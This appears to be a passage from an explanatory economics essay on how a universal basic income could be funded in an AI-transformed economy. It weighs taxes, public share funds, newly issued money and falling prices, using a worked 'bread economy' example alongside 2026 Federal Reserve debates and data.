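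People could also use a cash UBI to buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons the state might buy shares for them instead: some people would save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership could give a few people too much political power, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the best-known working example of public ownership that pays residents directly. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into a permanent fund. The fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world, and since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend. The dividend reached a record $3,284 in 2022 and was $1,000 in 2025. Norway's much larger oil fund helps pay for public services instead.

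Alaska's dividend is universal and unconditional, but it is too small to live on. The state's fund holds roughly 80 billion dollars, or a little over 100,000 dollars per resident. If Alaska paid out 5 per cent of that every year and spent none of it on public services, each person would get about 5,000 dollars a year. At the same rate, paying everyone 1,000 dollars a month would require a fund of 240,000 dollars per person.

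Public ownership has not protected Alaska's dividend from political cuts. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaska also had an easier start than an AI fund would have. The state already owned the land under its largest oil fields, and the oil couldn't move abroad. Private shareholders own most AI companies, so a government would first have to buy or take its stake.

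### Comparing the schemes

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) compares eleven policies for an economy with AGI by how much each would empower people, how well it would protect their welfare, whether it would last across different scenarios and how feasible it is. The essay appears on the website of the DeepMind Institute. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), Google DeepMind launched the institute in September 2026, and the institute's essays do not represent Google's official view.

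These criteria can favor different policies. A government could begin sending cash within months, whereas Alaska spent decades building its fund. But a future legislature could cut a cash payment more easily than it could take back shares that citizens legally own.

A related Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures and recommends starting with a negative income tax, under which people below a certain income receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. It calls this a "least regret" strategy, meaning one that should work reasonably well however disruptive AI proves to be. The ranking comes from an automated evaluation using multiple software agents, so it is a structured judgement, not evidence from places that have tried the policies.

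A negative income tax can produce the same incomes as a UBI. In the bread economy, a 50 per cent tax funded a UBI of 25 dollars and left the two inhabitants with 70 and 30. The state could instead set a threshold of 50 dollars, take half of any income above it and make up half of any shortfall below it. The richer inhabitant, with 90 dollars, would pay 20, and the poorer one, with 10, would receive 20. They would again have 70 and 30, but only 20 dollars would pass through the treasury instead of 50. But the tax office must know people's incomes before it can pay them, so someone who loses a job may have to wait for money they would already be getting under a UBI.

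## The case for letting prices fall and issuing nothing

Musk wants the state to send people newly created money, while his critics in the tax camp want to fund the payments from tax revenue or dividends. Two other groups oppose printing money for a UBI, for reasons that have little in common. Supporters of falling prices accept that AI may make goods abundant, and think the gains will reach everyone through cheaper goods. Critics of UBI doubt that AI will end paid work, or think the payment would do more harm than good.

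Sridhar Vembu, who founded the Indian software company Zoho, belongs to both groups. He faulted Musk for assuming that abundance would not lower prices, according to Business Today's *Sridhar Vembu challenges Musk’s no-inflation claim, calls ‘Universal High Income’ dystopian* (2026). He also doubts that AI will make human effort obsolete.

### Selgin's productivity norm

The fullest case for falling prices predates the current debate. In *Less Than Zero*, Selgin (1997) proposed a "productivity norm", under which the central bank would keep total spending (MV) on a steady path and let prices move inversely with productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital. Prices would fall when firms learned to make more from the same inputs, and rise when a war or bad harvest made goods scarcer.

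Suppose productivity in the bread economy grows by 3 per cent a year, with the same bakers and ovens, while total spending stays at 100 dollars. After one year there are 103 loaves, and each costs about 97 cents. The table compares the results after ten years with those of holding the price at a dollar, which requires spending to grow by 3 per cent a year. Both cases assume that wages keep their share of spending.

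| | At the start | After ten years of steady spending | After ten years of steady prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaves made | 100 | 134 | 134 |
| Total spending | $100 | $100 | $134 |
| Price of a loaf | $1.00 | $0.74 | $1.00 |
| A baker's wage | $50 | $50 | $67 |
| Loaves the baker can buy | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Loaves a pensioner on a fixed $10 can buy | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The baker does equally well whether bread gets cheaper or pay rises. The pensioner gains only if prices fall. So the choice of policy matters most to people with fixed incomes or savings in dollars, and to whoever owes them the money.

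Most central banks aim for inflation of about 2 per cent, so they would need a new target to adopt Selgin's rule. The blogger stonge, in *Will AI Cause Massive Deflation?*, expects the Federal Reserve to "soak up" any fall in prices that AI causes, and regards this as theft from the public. But the extra loaves still exist if the central bank holds prices up, and workers can buy them if their wages keep pace.

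### Why Selgin prefers falling prices

Changing a price costs money, because somebody has to work out the new price and put it on the shelf. Selgin imagines an economy that makes 1,000 goods from three inputs, such as labour, land and machines. The makers of one good become twice as productive. If total spending stays the same, the price of that good halves and no other price has to change. To keep the average price steady, the central bank must add enough money to raise the other 999 prices and the three input prices slightly. The first good still has to get cheaper, so the economy needs 1,003 price changes instead of one.

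Keeping the prices of goods steady can require fewer price changes than Selgin's rule if productivity rises by exactly the same percentage in every industry. Only the three input prices would then have to rise, whereas under Selgin's rule all 1,000 goods would need new prices. But productivity has rarely, if ever, risen that evenly.

The economists Basil Halperin and Daniele Caratelli later reached a similar result in a formal model, which Halperin explains in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He also mentions electronic labels, which let shops change prices cheaply. As these labels spread, the cost of changing prices becomes a weaker reason to prefer Selgin's rule, although wages will remain hard to renegotiate.

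Selgin also thinks falling prices can be fair to borrowers, and uses an example that Samuel Bailey published in 1837. One person lends another 100 pounds for a year, and prices unexpectedly halve. If they halve because spending collapses, the borrower probably earns fewer pounds and struggles to repay. If they halve because everyone can produce twice as much, the borrower earns as many pounds as before and the debt takes the same share of income. The lender gains, but not at the borrower's expense. Selgin argues that both might have agreed to the same terms if they had foreseen the growth.

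This reasoning holds only if the borrower shares in the growth. A baker with a mortgage who loses their job to a machine still owes the same number of dollars after prices fall.

His other main argument is that trying to prevent deflation can cause asset booms. A central bank that wants to stop prices from falling usually buys bonds, which lowers interest rates before it affects wages or prices in shops. Investors then borrow cheaply to buy shares or start projects that will lose money once interest rates return to normal.

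Selgin's main example is the United States in the 1920s, when productivity grew quickly but prices barely moved. The money supply grew by 4.6 per cent a year between 1921 and 1929. Profits at a sample of 99 industrial companies rose from 416 million dollars in 1924 to 1,065 million in 1929, while total wages rose by only about 6 per cent between 1923 and 1929. He thinks the new money caused the stock market boom and the crash, but played only a minor part in making the depression so long and deep. In a podcast summarised by the Cato Institute, he also links the Federal Reserve's low interest rates in the early 2000s to the housing bubble. Both episodes fit his theory, but we can't tell from either how large the booms would have been if prices had fallen.

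This argument is weaker against Musk's cheques than against bond purchases. The cheques would go to households, so they would first raise demand for what households buy. They would also add to banks' reserves, but the central bank could stop that from lowering interest rates by paying interest on the reserves.

A common objection to falling prices is that people would hoard cash if it gained value every year. Selgin answers with the example of a machine that costs 10,000 pounds and earns 500 pounds a year, a return of 5 per cent. If such machines become 4 per cent more productive each year and prices fall at the same rate, the machine still earns 500 pounds a year. Cash buys about 4 per cent more each year, but so does the money invested in the machine, so investing still returns about five percentage points more than holding cash.

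### When steady spending requires new money

Selgin's rule sometimes requires the central bank to create money, because total spending falls when people start to hold on to theirs. When the owners of the bread machines left 30 dollars idle, for instance, the central bank would have had to create 30 new dollars, which the state could have put into cheques. In this situation, Selgin and supporters of a calibrated basic income could agree on how much money to create.

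The rule can also allow spending to grow. *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, a post by elsiejang1, includes an example in which David Beckworth, a former student of Selgin's, applies the rule to AI. AI raises real output by 6 per cent a year and the central bank aims for 4 per cent growth in total spending, so prices fall by about 2 per cent a year. If velocity is steady, the money supply must grow by 4 per cent a year. Banks would normally create most of that money by lending, which leaves the Treasury little room to issue money for a UBI.

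The right growth rate for spending depends on how economists measure productivity. If they count only output per unit of labour, Selgin's rule says that total spending should grow as fast as the amount of labour in use. If they count capital too, the formula becomes:

spending growth = b × capital growth + (1 − b) × labour growth

Here b is capital's share of total income. When labour and capital grow at similar rates, the two versions give similar answers, but they could give opposite answers in an economy run by machines. Suppose the hours people work fall by 5 per cent a year, the stock of machines grows by 20 per cent, and capital's share is 80 per cent. Total spending would then shrink by 5 per cent a year under the labour version but grow by 15 per cent under the version with capital, and that growth could require a lot of new money. Selgin leaned towards the version with capital, but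 he was writing about economies in which capital's share stayed roughly constant.

### The critics who expect work to continue

Sanjeev Sanyal, the former Indian government adviser who disputed Musk's forecast for output, also disputes his forecast for jobs. He expects AI to cause "dislocation" but create new jobs in the medium term, and says a universal high income would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", Fox Business reported. But a government that prints its own currency can always make the payments, so the danger it faces is inflation rather than bankruptcy.

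Reason predicts that people will keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI becomes smarter than they are at everything, partly because people value dealing with other people. Comparative advantage means being relatively better at one task than at others. If machines are better at everything but too few to do everything, more gets produced when they do the tasks where their lead is largest and people do the rest.

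Reason's example is translation, where AI was already good in 2023. The journalist Timothy Lee found that translation had become cheaper and customers were buying more of it. Some translators had specialised in legal or medical texts, which still needed human oversight. Others used AI to work faster, and some had left the trade.

Comparative advantage can guarantee that people have something useful to do, but not that they earn a living from it. If a robot can do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than that. Wages could stay higher where customers insist on a human, so Reason's case depends heavily on how much such work there will be.

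Peter C. Earle argues in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* that issuing money only "redistributes claims on output" and cannot create income. The new money also reaches some people and markets before others. If the government gives a builder 100 new dollars, the builder can spend them before prices rise. Those purchases raise the price of timber, for example, and timber merchants then spend their extra income on something else. People whose incomes rise last pay higher prices in the meantime. Earle adds that these uneven price changes can mislead investors into starting projects that later fail.

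A UBI would avoid part of this problem because everyone would receive the money on the same day. Some prices would still move first, probably those of food and rent if most of the money went to people with low incomes. Earle's point about claims is right when the economy is at full capacity, but redistributing claims on output is the purpose of a UBI. His point therefore counts more against Musk's suggestion that nobody would have to give anything up than against the payment itself.

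In November 2026, after Democrats won control of Congress, *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Bandoch and Corinth, 2026) urged the party to reject UBI, warning that it would cost trillions of dollars a year, risk renewed inflation and weaken the incentive to work. Paying 1,000 dollars a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would have a gross cost of about 3.2 trillion dollars a year, but the net cost would be lower.

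In the bread economy, a UBI funded by an income tax left the price of a loaf unchanged. Such a UBI could still raise prices if it led people to work less, because fewer goods would be on sale. Reason also warns that people may stop looking for new work just as AI destroys their old jobs. That would do serious harm if new jobs are available, but much less if machines can do the work anyway.

### People with no income

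Cheaper goods don't help someone who has no money, because they can't buy bread at a dollar a loaf or at 74 cents. elsiejang1 supports Selgin's rule but calls this its "hardest constraint", because keeping total spending steady doesn't determine who does the spending.

Workers can lose out well before their wages reach zero. Suppose they receive 60 of the 100 dollars that the bread economy spends each year, and bread falls from a dollar to 74 cents over ten years. If their income falls to 45 dollars in that time, they can buy about as much bread as before. If it falls further, they are worse off even though bread is a quarter cheaper.

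Prices may also fail to fall. elsiejang1 warns that AI could leave one company dominating many industries, and that company would have little reason to pass on its lower costs. In the bread economy, such a company could use better machines to bake the same 100 loaves with fewer bakers. Bread would still cost a dollar, and the wages of the bakers it no longer employed would become the owner's profit. Falling prices can spread the gains from AI only if companies compete for customers.

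Bandoch and Corinth would help people through work incentives, training and apprenticeships. The government could also top up the wages of workers who could earn only a few dollars an hour. None of these measures would support someone nobody will hire, so they will be enough only if the forecast that jobs will remain is correct.

Supporters of falling prices can point out that savings would buy more each year. If prices fell in line with productivity growth of 3 per cent a year, 1,000 dollars that buys 1,000 loaves now would buy about 1,340 in ten years. The American Spectator says people will still need to save, because abundance doesn't remove uncertainty about the future. But people who live from pay cheque to pay cheque have little to fall back on when their pay stops.

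Falling prices also make charity and targeted aid go further. Money that buys a donor ten loaves today could buy more than 13 in ten years, and a fixed unemployment benefit would gain as much purchasing power without parliament voting to raise it. elsiejang1 mentions a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate a large share of any extraordinary profits. But if millions of people lost all their income, voluntary gifts would be an unreliable way to feed them.

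In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin says monetary policy "cannot solve the problem" because the problem is redistribution. He sees the central bank's job as avoiding making the transition worse, and thinks a UBI might be reasonable if AI makes the economy rich enough.

The state could therefore let prices fall and still pay a UBI. Suppose machines double the bread supply to 200 loaves while total spending stays at 100 dollars, so a loaf costs 50 cents. The 50 per cent tax and 25-dollar UBI from the earlier example again leave one inhabitant with 70 dollars and the other with 30, which now buy 140 and 60 loaves. They could buy the same amounts when the state printed 100 dollars and kept the price of a loaf at a dollar.

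## Whether AI will lower the general price level

Musk's case for printing money rests on a forecast that AI will otherwise make prices fall. Prices can fall because machines produce more goods, which economists call supply-led deflation, or because people who have lost their wages buy less, which they call demand-led deflation. People debating this often confuse the two.

Suppose ten bakers earn six dollars each for making the bread economy's 100 loaves, and the owners keep the other 40 dollars as profit. The price of a loaf could then fall by 10 per cent in either of these ways:

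| | At the start | Supply-led fall | Demand-led fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $100 | $100 | $72 |
| Loaves made | 100 | 111 | 80 |
| Price of a loaf | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Bakers employed | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Total wages | $60 | $60 | $48 |
| Profit | $40 | $40 | $24 |

In the supply-led case, better ovens let the same bakers make more bread. Wages and profits stay the same in dollars and buy 11 per cent more. In the demand-led case, customers spend less. The owners can't easily cut wages, so they lower the price a little and lay off two bakers. Profit falls by 40 per cent, because each loaf costs as much to make as before but sells for less. The laid-off bakers then buy less bread, so spending may fall again.

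A price index would show the same fall in both cases, so economists have to look at output, profits and employment to tell them apart. The difference matters for a UBI because only a demand-led fall leaves idle bakers whom new money could put back to work. AI could also cause both kinds of fall at once if machines raised output while their owners left part of their profits unspent.

### What a central bank would do

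Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, called its 2 per cent inflation goal "a firm, fixed target" in his speech *In Our Time* (August 2026). A central bank with such a target tries to offset both kinds of deflation by cutting interest rates so that people and firms borrow and spend more. If AI raised output growth to 6 per cent a year, total spending would have to grow by about 8 per cent a year to keep inflation at 2 per cent. The Federal Reserve would try to generate that spending through extra lending, without giving money to households.

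Lasting deflation would therefore mean that the central bank had chosen to let prices fall, as Selgin recommends, or had tried to stop the fall and failed. It could fail because interest rates can't go far below zero before people move their money into cash.

Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus expected inflation. Suppose people will buy everything the economy can produce only if the real rate is minus 1 per cent. If they expect 2 per cent inflation, the central bank can set its rate at 1 per cent. If they expect prices to fall by 3 per cent a year, the central bank would need a rate of minus 4 per cent. At a stated rate of zero, the real rate would still be 3 per cent, so people would buy less than the economy can produce and prices could fall faster.

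The Federal Reserve's interest rate was around 3.6 per cent in March 2026 (Wiseman 2026, *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*). The Fed cut its rate by roughly five percentage points in response to each of the downturns that began in 2001 and 2007, so a severe slump could leave it with no room to cut further. It could then buy bonds, but this works mainly by lowering long-term interest rates, which may already be low.

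The case for direct payments is much stronger at that point, because they raise spending without anyone having to borrow. Warsh would support them only reluctantly, since he wants to use unconventional policies "sparingly, if at all" outside genuine crises. The argument supports only a temporary payment, sized to the shortfall in spending. Once spending recovers, the state would need another reason to keep creating money for a UBI.

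### Falling prices in the past

Between 1879 and 1897, American prices fell by a little over 1 per cent a year on average, while output grew by almost 4 per cent a year. Railways, steel mills and new farmland raised production, and the gold standard limited the growth of the money supply. But a severe depression began in 1893, and indebted farmers campaigned for the government to coin more silver, which would have raised the price of their crops.

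The Great Depression was far worse. Between 1929 and 1933, American consumer prices and real output each fell by about a quarter, and total spending fell by almost half. Thousands of banks failed, the money supply shrank by about a third, and unemployment reached about 25 per cent.

In *Good versus Bad Deflation*, Michael Bordo, John Landon Lane and Angela Redish (2004) tried to separate the two kinds of deflation in the United States, Britain and Germany under the gold standard. They used a statistical model to divide changes in prices and output into the effects of supply, money and other sources of demand. Both growing supply and a shortage of money pushed prices down, but the shortage did little damage to output, so they concluded that the deflation was mostly good. They attributed the limited damage to prices adjusting quickly to changes in spending, which may be less true of an economy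 with rigid wages and large household debts.

*The costs of deflations* (Claudio Borio and colleagues, 2015), a Bank for International Settlements study of up to 38 economies over 140 years, found only a weak link between falling consumer prices and slow growth, and it came mostly from the Great Depression. Falling property prices had a stronger link with slow growth, particularly where private debt was high. But averaging harmless and harmful deflations together can hide great damage from the ones caused by falling demand. Deflation has also been rare since the Second World War, so there is little evidence about how it would affect a modern economy.

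### Why debt makes deflation dangerous

The economist Irving Fisher explained how deflation can feed on itself in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933). Borrowers who owe too much sell what they own to repay their loans. Their sales push prices down, and each repayment to a bank destroys money. Firms then earn less but owe as many dollars as before, so they lay people off or go bankrupt. That alarms other borrowers, who hurry to sell as well.

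Fisher estimated that by early 1933 Americans had reduced their debts by about 20 per cent in dollars, but each dollar had gained about 75 per cent in value. The real burden of their debts had therefore risen by 40 per cent.

Suppose a household earns 60,000 dollars a year and borrows 260,000 at a fixed 4 per cent to buy a 300,000-dollar house. Repaying the loan over 30 years costs about 15,000 dollars a year. Prices, wages and house values then fall by 5 per cent a year.

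| | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | $60,000 | $46,400 | $35,900 |
| Payment as a share of income | 25% | 32% | 42% |
| Debt still owed | $260,000 | $235,000 | $204,000 |
| The same debt at starting prices | $260,000 | $304,000 | $341,000 |
| Value of the house | $300,000 | $232,000 | $180,000 |

After ten years of payments the household owes 56,000 dollars less, but the remaining debt would buy almost a third more goods than the original debt would have at the start. The loan's real interest rate is about 9 per cent. The household can't easily switch to a cheaper loan because it owes more than the house is worth.

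If the household shared in the growth and still earned 60,000 dollars, as in Selgin's defence of falling prices, its mortgage payment would stay at a quarter of its income. But if AI moved income from people with mortgages to people who own machines, Fisher's debt-deflation spiral could start even while total spending held steady.

### The Federal Reserve's dispute over AI

Before he became Federal Reserve chair, Warsh wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force", as Axios reported in *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*. He expected companies to produce more from the same resources, which would let the economy grow faster without inflation and let the Fed cut interest rates. His forecast is weaker than Musk's because Warsh predicted lower inflation rather than falling prices.

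Several of Warsh's colleagues think that AI will raise spending before it raises output. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues that it matters whether people expect a productivity boom, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates*. In 1995, few people had noticed how much more productive computers were making companies. Output grew faster than expected and inflation stayed low. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed chair, persuaded his colleagues in 1996 not to raise rates.

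By 1999 people expected the boom to continue, so companies invested heavily and shareholders spent some of their gains. Demand rose before the output expected to meet it, and Greenspan's Federal Reserve then raised its rate from 4.75 to 6.5 per cent in less than a year. Goolsbee sees a similar danger when people spend and invest now because they expect productivity to rise later. His example, reported in Yung's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*, is Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where data centres had contributed to a shortage of heating and air-conditioning workers.

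Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, expects companies to borrow to invest in AI and families to save less because they expect higher wages. Wiseman quotes his conclusion that the boom is "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Another governor, Lisa Cook, pointed to higher prices for chips, software, construction labour, electricity and water. She said companies had announced plans to invest about 1.5 trillion dollars in data centres, so more demand for these inputs was coming.

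This dispute also affects how soon rate cuts might run out. If AI makes investment more profitable, companies will want to borrow even at higher interest rates. That raises the neutral rate, the interest rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. In one model that Yung cites, the neutral rate had risen by a percentage point, to above 3.5 per cent, by the end of the 1990s boom. A higher neutral rate would give the central bank more room to cut in a slump and make emergency cheques less necessary. The neutral rate could fall instead if AI's profits went mainly to people who save most of their income.

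Outside economists were also sceptical of Warsh's forecast. After his nomination in January 2026, the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled 45 of them for the Financial Times. Almost 60 per cent expected AI to lower inflation by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook*. This result counts against early rate cuts, but two years is too short to test Musk's predictions for the 2030s.

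Longer-term forecasts vary widely. Kedia (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform*, compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over a decade with a Goldman Sachs projection that it will add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth every year. If spending grew by 4 per cent a year with or without AI, and output would grow by 2 per cent without it, inflation without AI would be 2 per cent. Acemoglu's figure would leave that rate almost unchanged, while Goldman's would lower it to about half a per cent, still short of deflation.

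These estimates may be too low. Acemoglu's estimate dates from 2024, and Warsh noted in August that AI had since progressed faster than even its evangelists had predicted. He cited reports that the two leading AI companies were selling access to their models at a rate of more than 100 billion dollars a year, over six times the rate a year earlier. That spending reflects how much customers use AI, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it.

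### Prices, productivity and jobs in late 2026

The general price level in the United States is still rising. Consumer prices rose by 3.7 per cent in the year to September 2026, and the separate index that the Federal Reserve targets rose by 3.6 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). Consumer prices rose by another 0.4 per cent in October. That month has no annual figure because a government shutdown interrupted data collection a year earlier (Cameron, 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). Over the five years to October 2026, consumer prices rose by 22 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*.

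*Price pressures persisted in October* (Courtenay Brown, 2026) shows that prices fell by 0.42 per cent in June. But a single month of falling prices isn't deflation, and prices had jumped by 0.87 per cent in March and were rising quickly again by September. The war with Iran had also raised oil prices since February, so the overall figures don't show the effect of AI separately.

Some individual prices offer better evidence. Building data centres has raised demand for chips, electronic components and copper, which has made consumer electronics more expensive. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

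The productivity figures look more encouraging for Warsh. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, while the labour cost of each unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7 per cent. Unit costs should fall if disinflation is supply-led. However, quarterly figures are volatile, and productivity rose 2.1 per cent over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

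It is also unclear how much AI has contributed to the faster growth in productivity, which began before most companies had adopted AI. Axios reported that Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said companies had told her they hadn't seen the gains yet.

The latest job figures are hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the government lowered its figures for the previous two months by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

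None of this resembles the demand-led column of the bread table. When Warsh spoke in August, consumer spending had risen by more than 2 per cent over the past year after inflation, and large companies' profits by more than 20 per cent. The Federal Reserve held rates steady at its June meeting, and Warsh announced a task force on productivity and jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). By the July meeting, the Fed's rate-setters agreed unanimously that inflation was too high, and in September they raised rates for the first time since 2023. Economists expected another rise even after November's job losses, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

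### Why companies may automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competition keeps companies replacing workers even when the layoffs deprive them of customers, because each company bears only a small part of the damage it does to demand.

Suppose seven identical companies employ workers at 100 dollars each, and AI could do any of these jobs for 30 dollars. Replacing a worker saves a company 70 dollars. The worker finds only 30 dollars of income elsewhere, and would have spent half of the lost 70 dollars on the seven companies' products. Their combined sales fall by 35 dollars, but the company that replaced the worker loses only five dollars of that, and its six rivals lose the other 30.

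Some jobs are harder to hand over to AI than others, so each further replacement costs more to set up. With N companies, the model gives these shares of jobs replaced:

each company acting alone: (s − ℓ/N) / k

all companies acting together: (s − ℓ) / k

Here s is the saving from replacing a worker, ℓ is the loss in combined sales, and k measures how quickly the set-up cost rises. If k is 100 dollars, companies acting alone replace 65 per cent of their workers, although replacing 35 per cent would bring them the most profit as a group. Automation then adds about 1.60 dollars to profit for each original job, instead of the 6.10 dollars or so it would add at 35 per cent. The owners lose from the race to automate, as well as the workers. No company can avoid this loss by holding back, since it would give up its own savings and still lose sales when its rivals automated.

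In this basic version, AI produces no more than the workers it replaces, so output stays the same and prices fall only because people spend less (demand-led deflation). If AI can produce more per task, companies in the model automate even further, because each hopes to take customers from the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that cheaper goods would then offset some of the harm.

A fixed UBI would raise every company's sales and give displaced workers something to live on. But a company deciding whether to replace a worker would still compare a saving of 70 dollars with a loss of five dollars, so it would automate just as much. A tax on all profits wouldn't change the decision either, because it takes the same fraction of profit whether or not the company automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax of 30 dollars on each job replaced, which would make the company pay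 for the sales its rivals lose.

The result depends on the basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits on the companies' products. The problem shrinks if some of that money returns as spending. A central bank could also replace the lost spending, as could a UBI that rose whenever wages fell. If either replaced all of it, automation would no longer reduce anyone's sales. Companies would automate slightly more, at 70 per cent, but without harming one another. The paper's finding about UBI therefore applies to a fixed payment, and is a weaker objection to Howlett's proposal to adjust the payment according to spare capacity.

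### What if the cheap goods come last?

Warsh now accepts that AI is "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side", as he said in October (ABC News, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy*, 2026). In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) calls Warsh's theory a long-run bet and says that AI is clearly adding to inflation for now. In a World Economic Forum survey that Axios cites, economists expected most industries to wait another two years for notable productivity gains from AI.

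Layoffs can come before the data centres, power stations and robot factories are built, because those take years and software can replace office workers within months. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its head, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary.

Suppose software replaces half the bakers without producing any more bread. The owners spend their larger profits on bread, and also borrow $20 of newly created money to build ovens that will take two years to finish. The builders spend this money on bread, so people now spend $120 on 100 loaves and a loaf costs $1.20. The unemployed bakers need an income immediately. If the state prints $30 for them, the price rises to $1.50. If it instead gives them $30 taken from what the owners would have spent on bread, the price stays at $1.20.

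Once the ovens double the supply, the price would fall to 60 cents with spending at 120 dollars. The state could then print up to 80 dollars a year without pushing the price above the original one dollar. The same cheque can therefore cause inflation in one year and be harmless two years later, but the bakers need food in both years.

AI might also take longer than expected to make goods abundant. Rugaber reports that in November Warsh warned that investors' expected returns on AI could fall, which could bring down share prices, slow the economy and raise unemployment. If companies then stopped building data centres and rate cuts couldn't revive spending, the state would have a good reason to send people newly created money, even though AI had not produced the abundant, cheap goods that Musk expects.

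## How much money can be issued before prices rise

A state that pays people with new money can create only so much before prices rise. Ben Bernanke, quoted in Econlib (2017), argued that if prices never responded to new money, a central bank could print enough to buy unlimited goods and assets, which is impossible. His argument doesn't show where the limit lies, but the quantity equation gives an estimate, provided the velocity of money stays steady.

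With V fixed, MV = PY means that money has to grow in the same proportion as the dollar value of output. If real output grows at a rate g and the state accepts inflation of π, that value is multiplied by (1 + g)(1 + π). Gross domestic product (GDP) is the dollar value of everything an economy produces in a year, or PY. If m is the stock of money divided by GDP, the most the state can issue in a year is:

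new money as a share of starting GDP = m × ((1 + g)(1 + π) − 1)

In the bread economy, each of the 100 dollars was spent once a year, buying 100 dollars' worth of bread in total, so m was 1. Machines then doubled the number of loaves, so g was also 1. With no inflation, the formula gives 1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 1, or 100 new dollars, as in the earlier example.

In the United States, m is lower. GDP was running at about 31 trillion dollars a year in the third quarter of 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures*, M2, the usual American measure of broad money, averaged 22.1 trillion dollars that quarter, and base money averaged 5.6 trillion. That makes m about 0.7 for broad money and 0.18 for base money. A lower m leaves less room for cheques, because each new dollar keeps circulating and adds more to yearly spending. At 0.7, each new dollar adds about 1.40 dollars to spending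 every year.

The table shows the most money that can be issued without inflation, for roughly 270 million adults. The last row uses the growth Musk predicts, tenfold in ten years.

| Real growth in a year | Limit using broad money | Per adult per year | Limit using base money | Per adult per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% of GDP | $1,600 | 0.4% of GDP | $400 |
| 3% | 2.1% | $2,400 | 0.5% | $600 |
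| 10% | 7.0% | $8,000 | 1.8% | $2,100 |
| 16% | 11.2% | $12,900 | 2.9% | $3,300 |
| 25.9% | 18.1% | $20,800 | 4.7% | $5,400 |

At 3 per cent growth, the state could pay each adult 200 dollars a month on the more generous measure and 50 dollars on the other. Accepting 2 per cent inflation would raise the higher figure to about 340 dollars, but the extra would come from everyone who holds money, because inflation reduces what their money can buy.

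### The money banks create

The broad-money figures assume that the state creates all the new money, but banks currently create most of it by lending. In the year to October 2026, M2 grew by $1.31 trillion and base money by $98 billion. If the state had also sent out $1.31 trillion in cheques while banks lent as before, M2 would have grown by about 12 per cent instead of 6.

With 3 per cent growth and steady prices, M2 can grow by about 650 billion dollars a year. If banks keep creating deposits in their present proportion to base money, they will supply about 480 billion of that. The state can then issue the remaining 170 billion, which is the 50 dollars a month in the table. Not all of this is extra revenue, because the Federal Reserve already uses new base money to buy bonds and pays any profit to the Treasury.

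Banks don't lend a fixed multiple of their reserves, so the central bank can change the split between bank lending and money issued for the basic income by raising interest rates, as in Howlett's calibrated basic income. But part of the burden then falls on people who would have borrowed to buy a house or start a business.

There may be no room to issue extra money at the moment. American output grew at an annual rate of 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 per cent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If output grew by about 3 per cent over the year, M2 could have grown by about 1.12 trillion dollars with inflation at the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target. M2 grew by more than that without any basic income payments, and inflation was well above the target.

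### Banning banks from creating money

The state could claim the larger amount by requiring full-reserve banking, under which a bank must hold a dollar of base money for every dollar in its customers' accounts. Chicago economists proposed this in 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed, and Irving Fisher campaigned for it. Swiss voters rejected a version in 2018 by about three to one.

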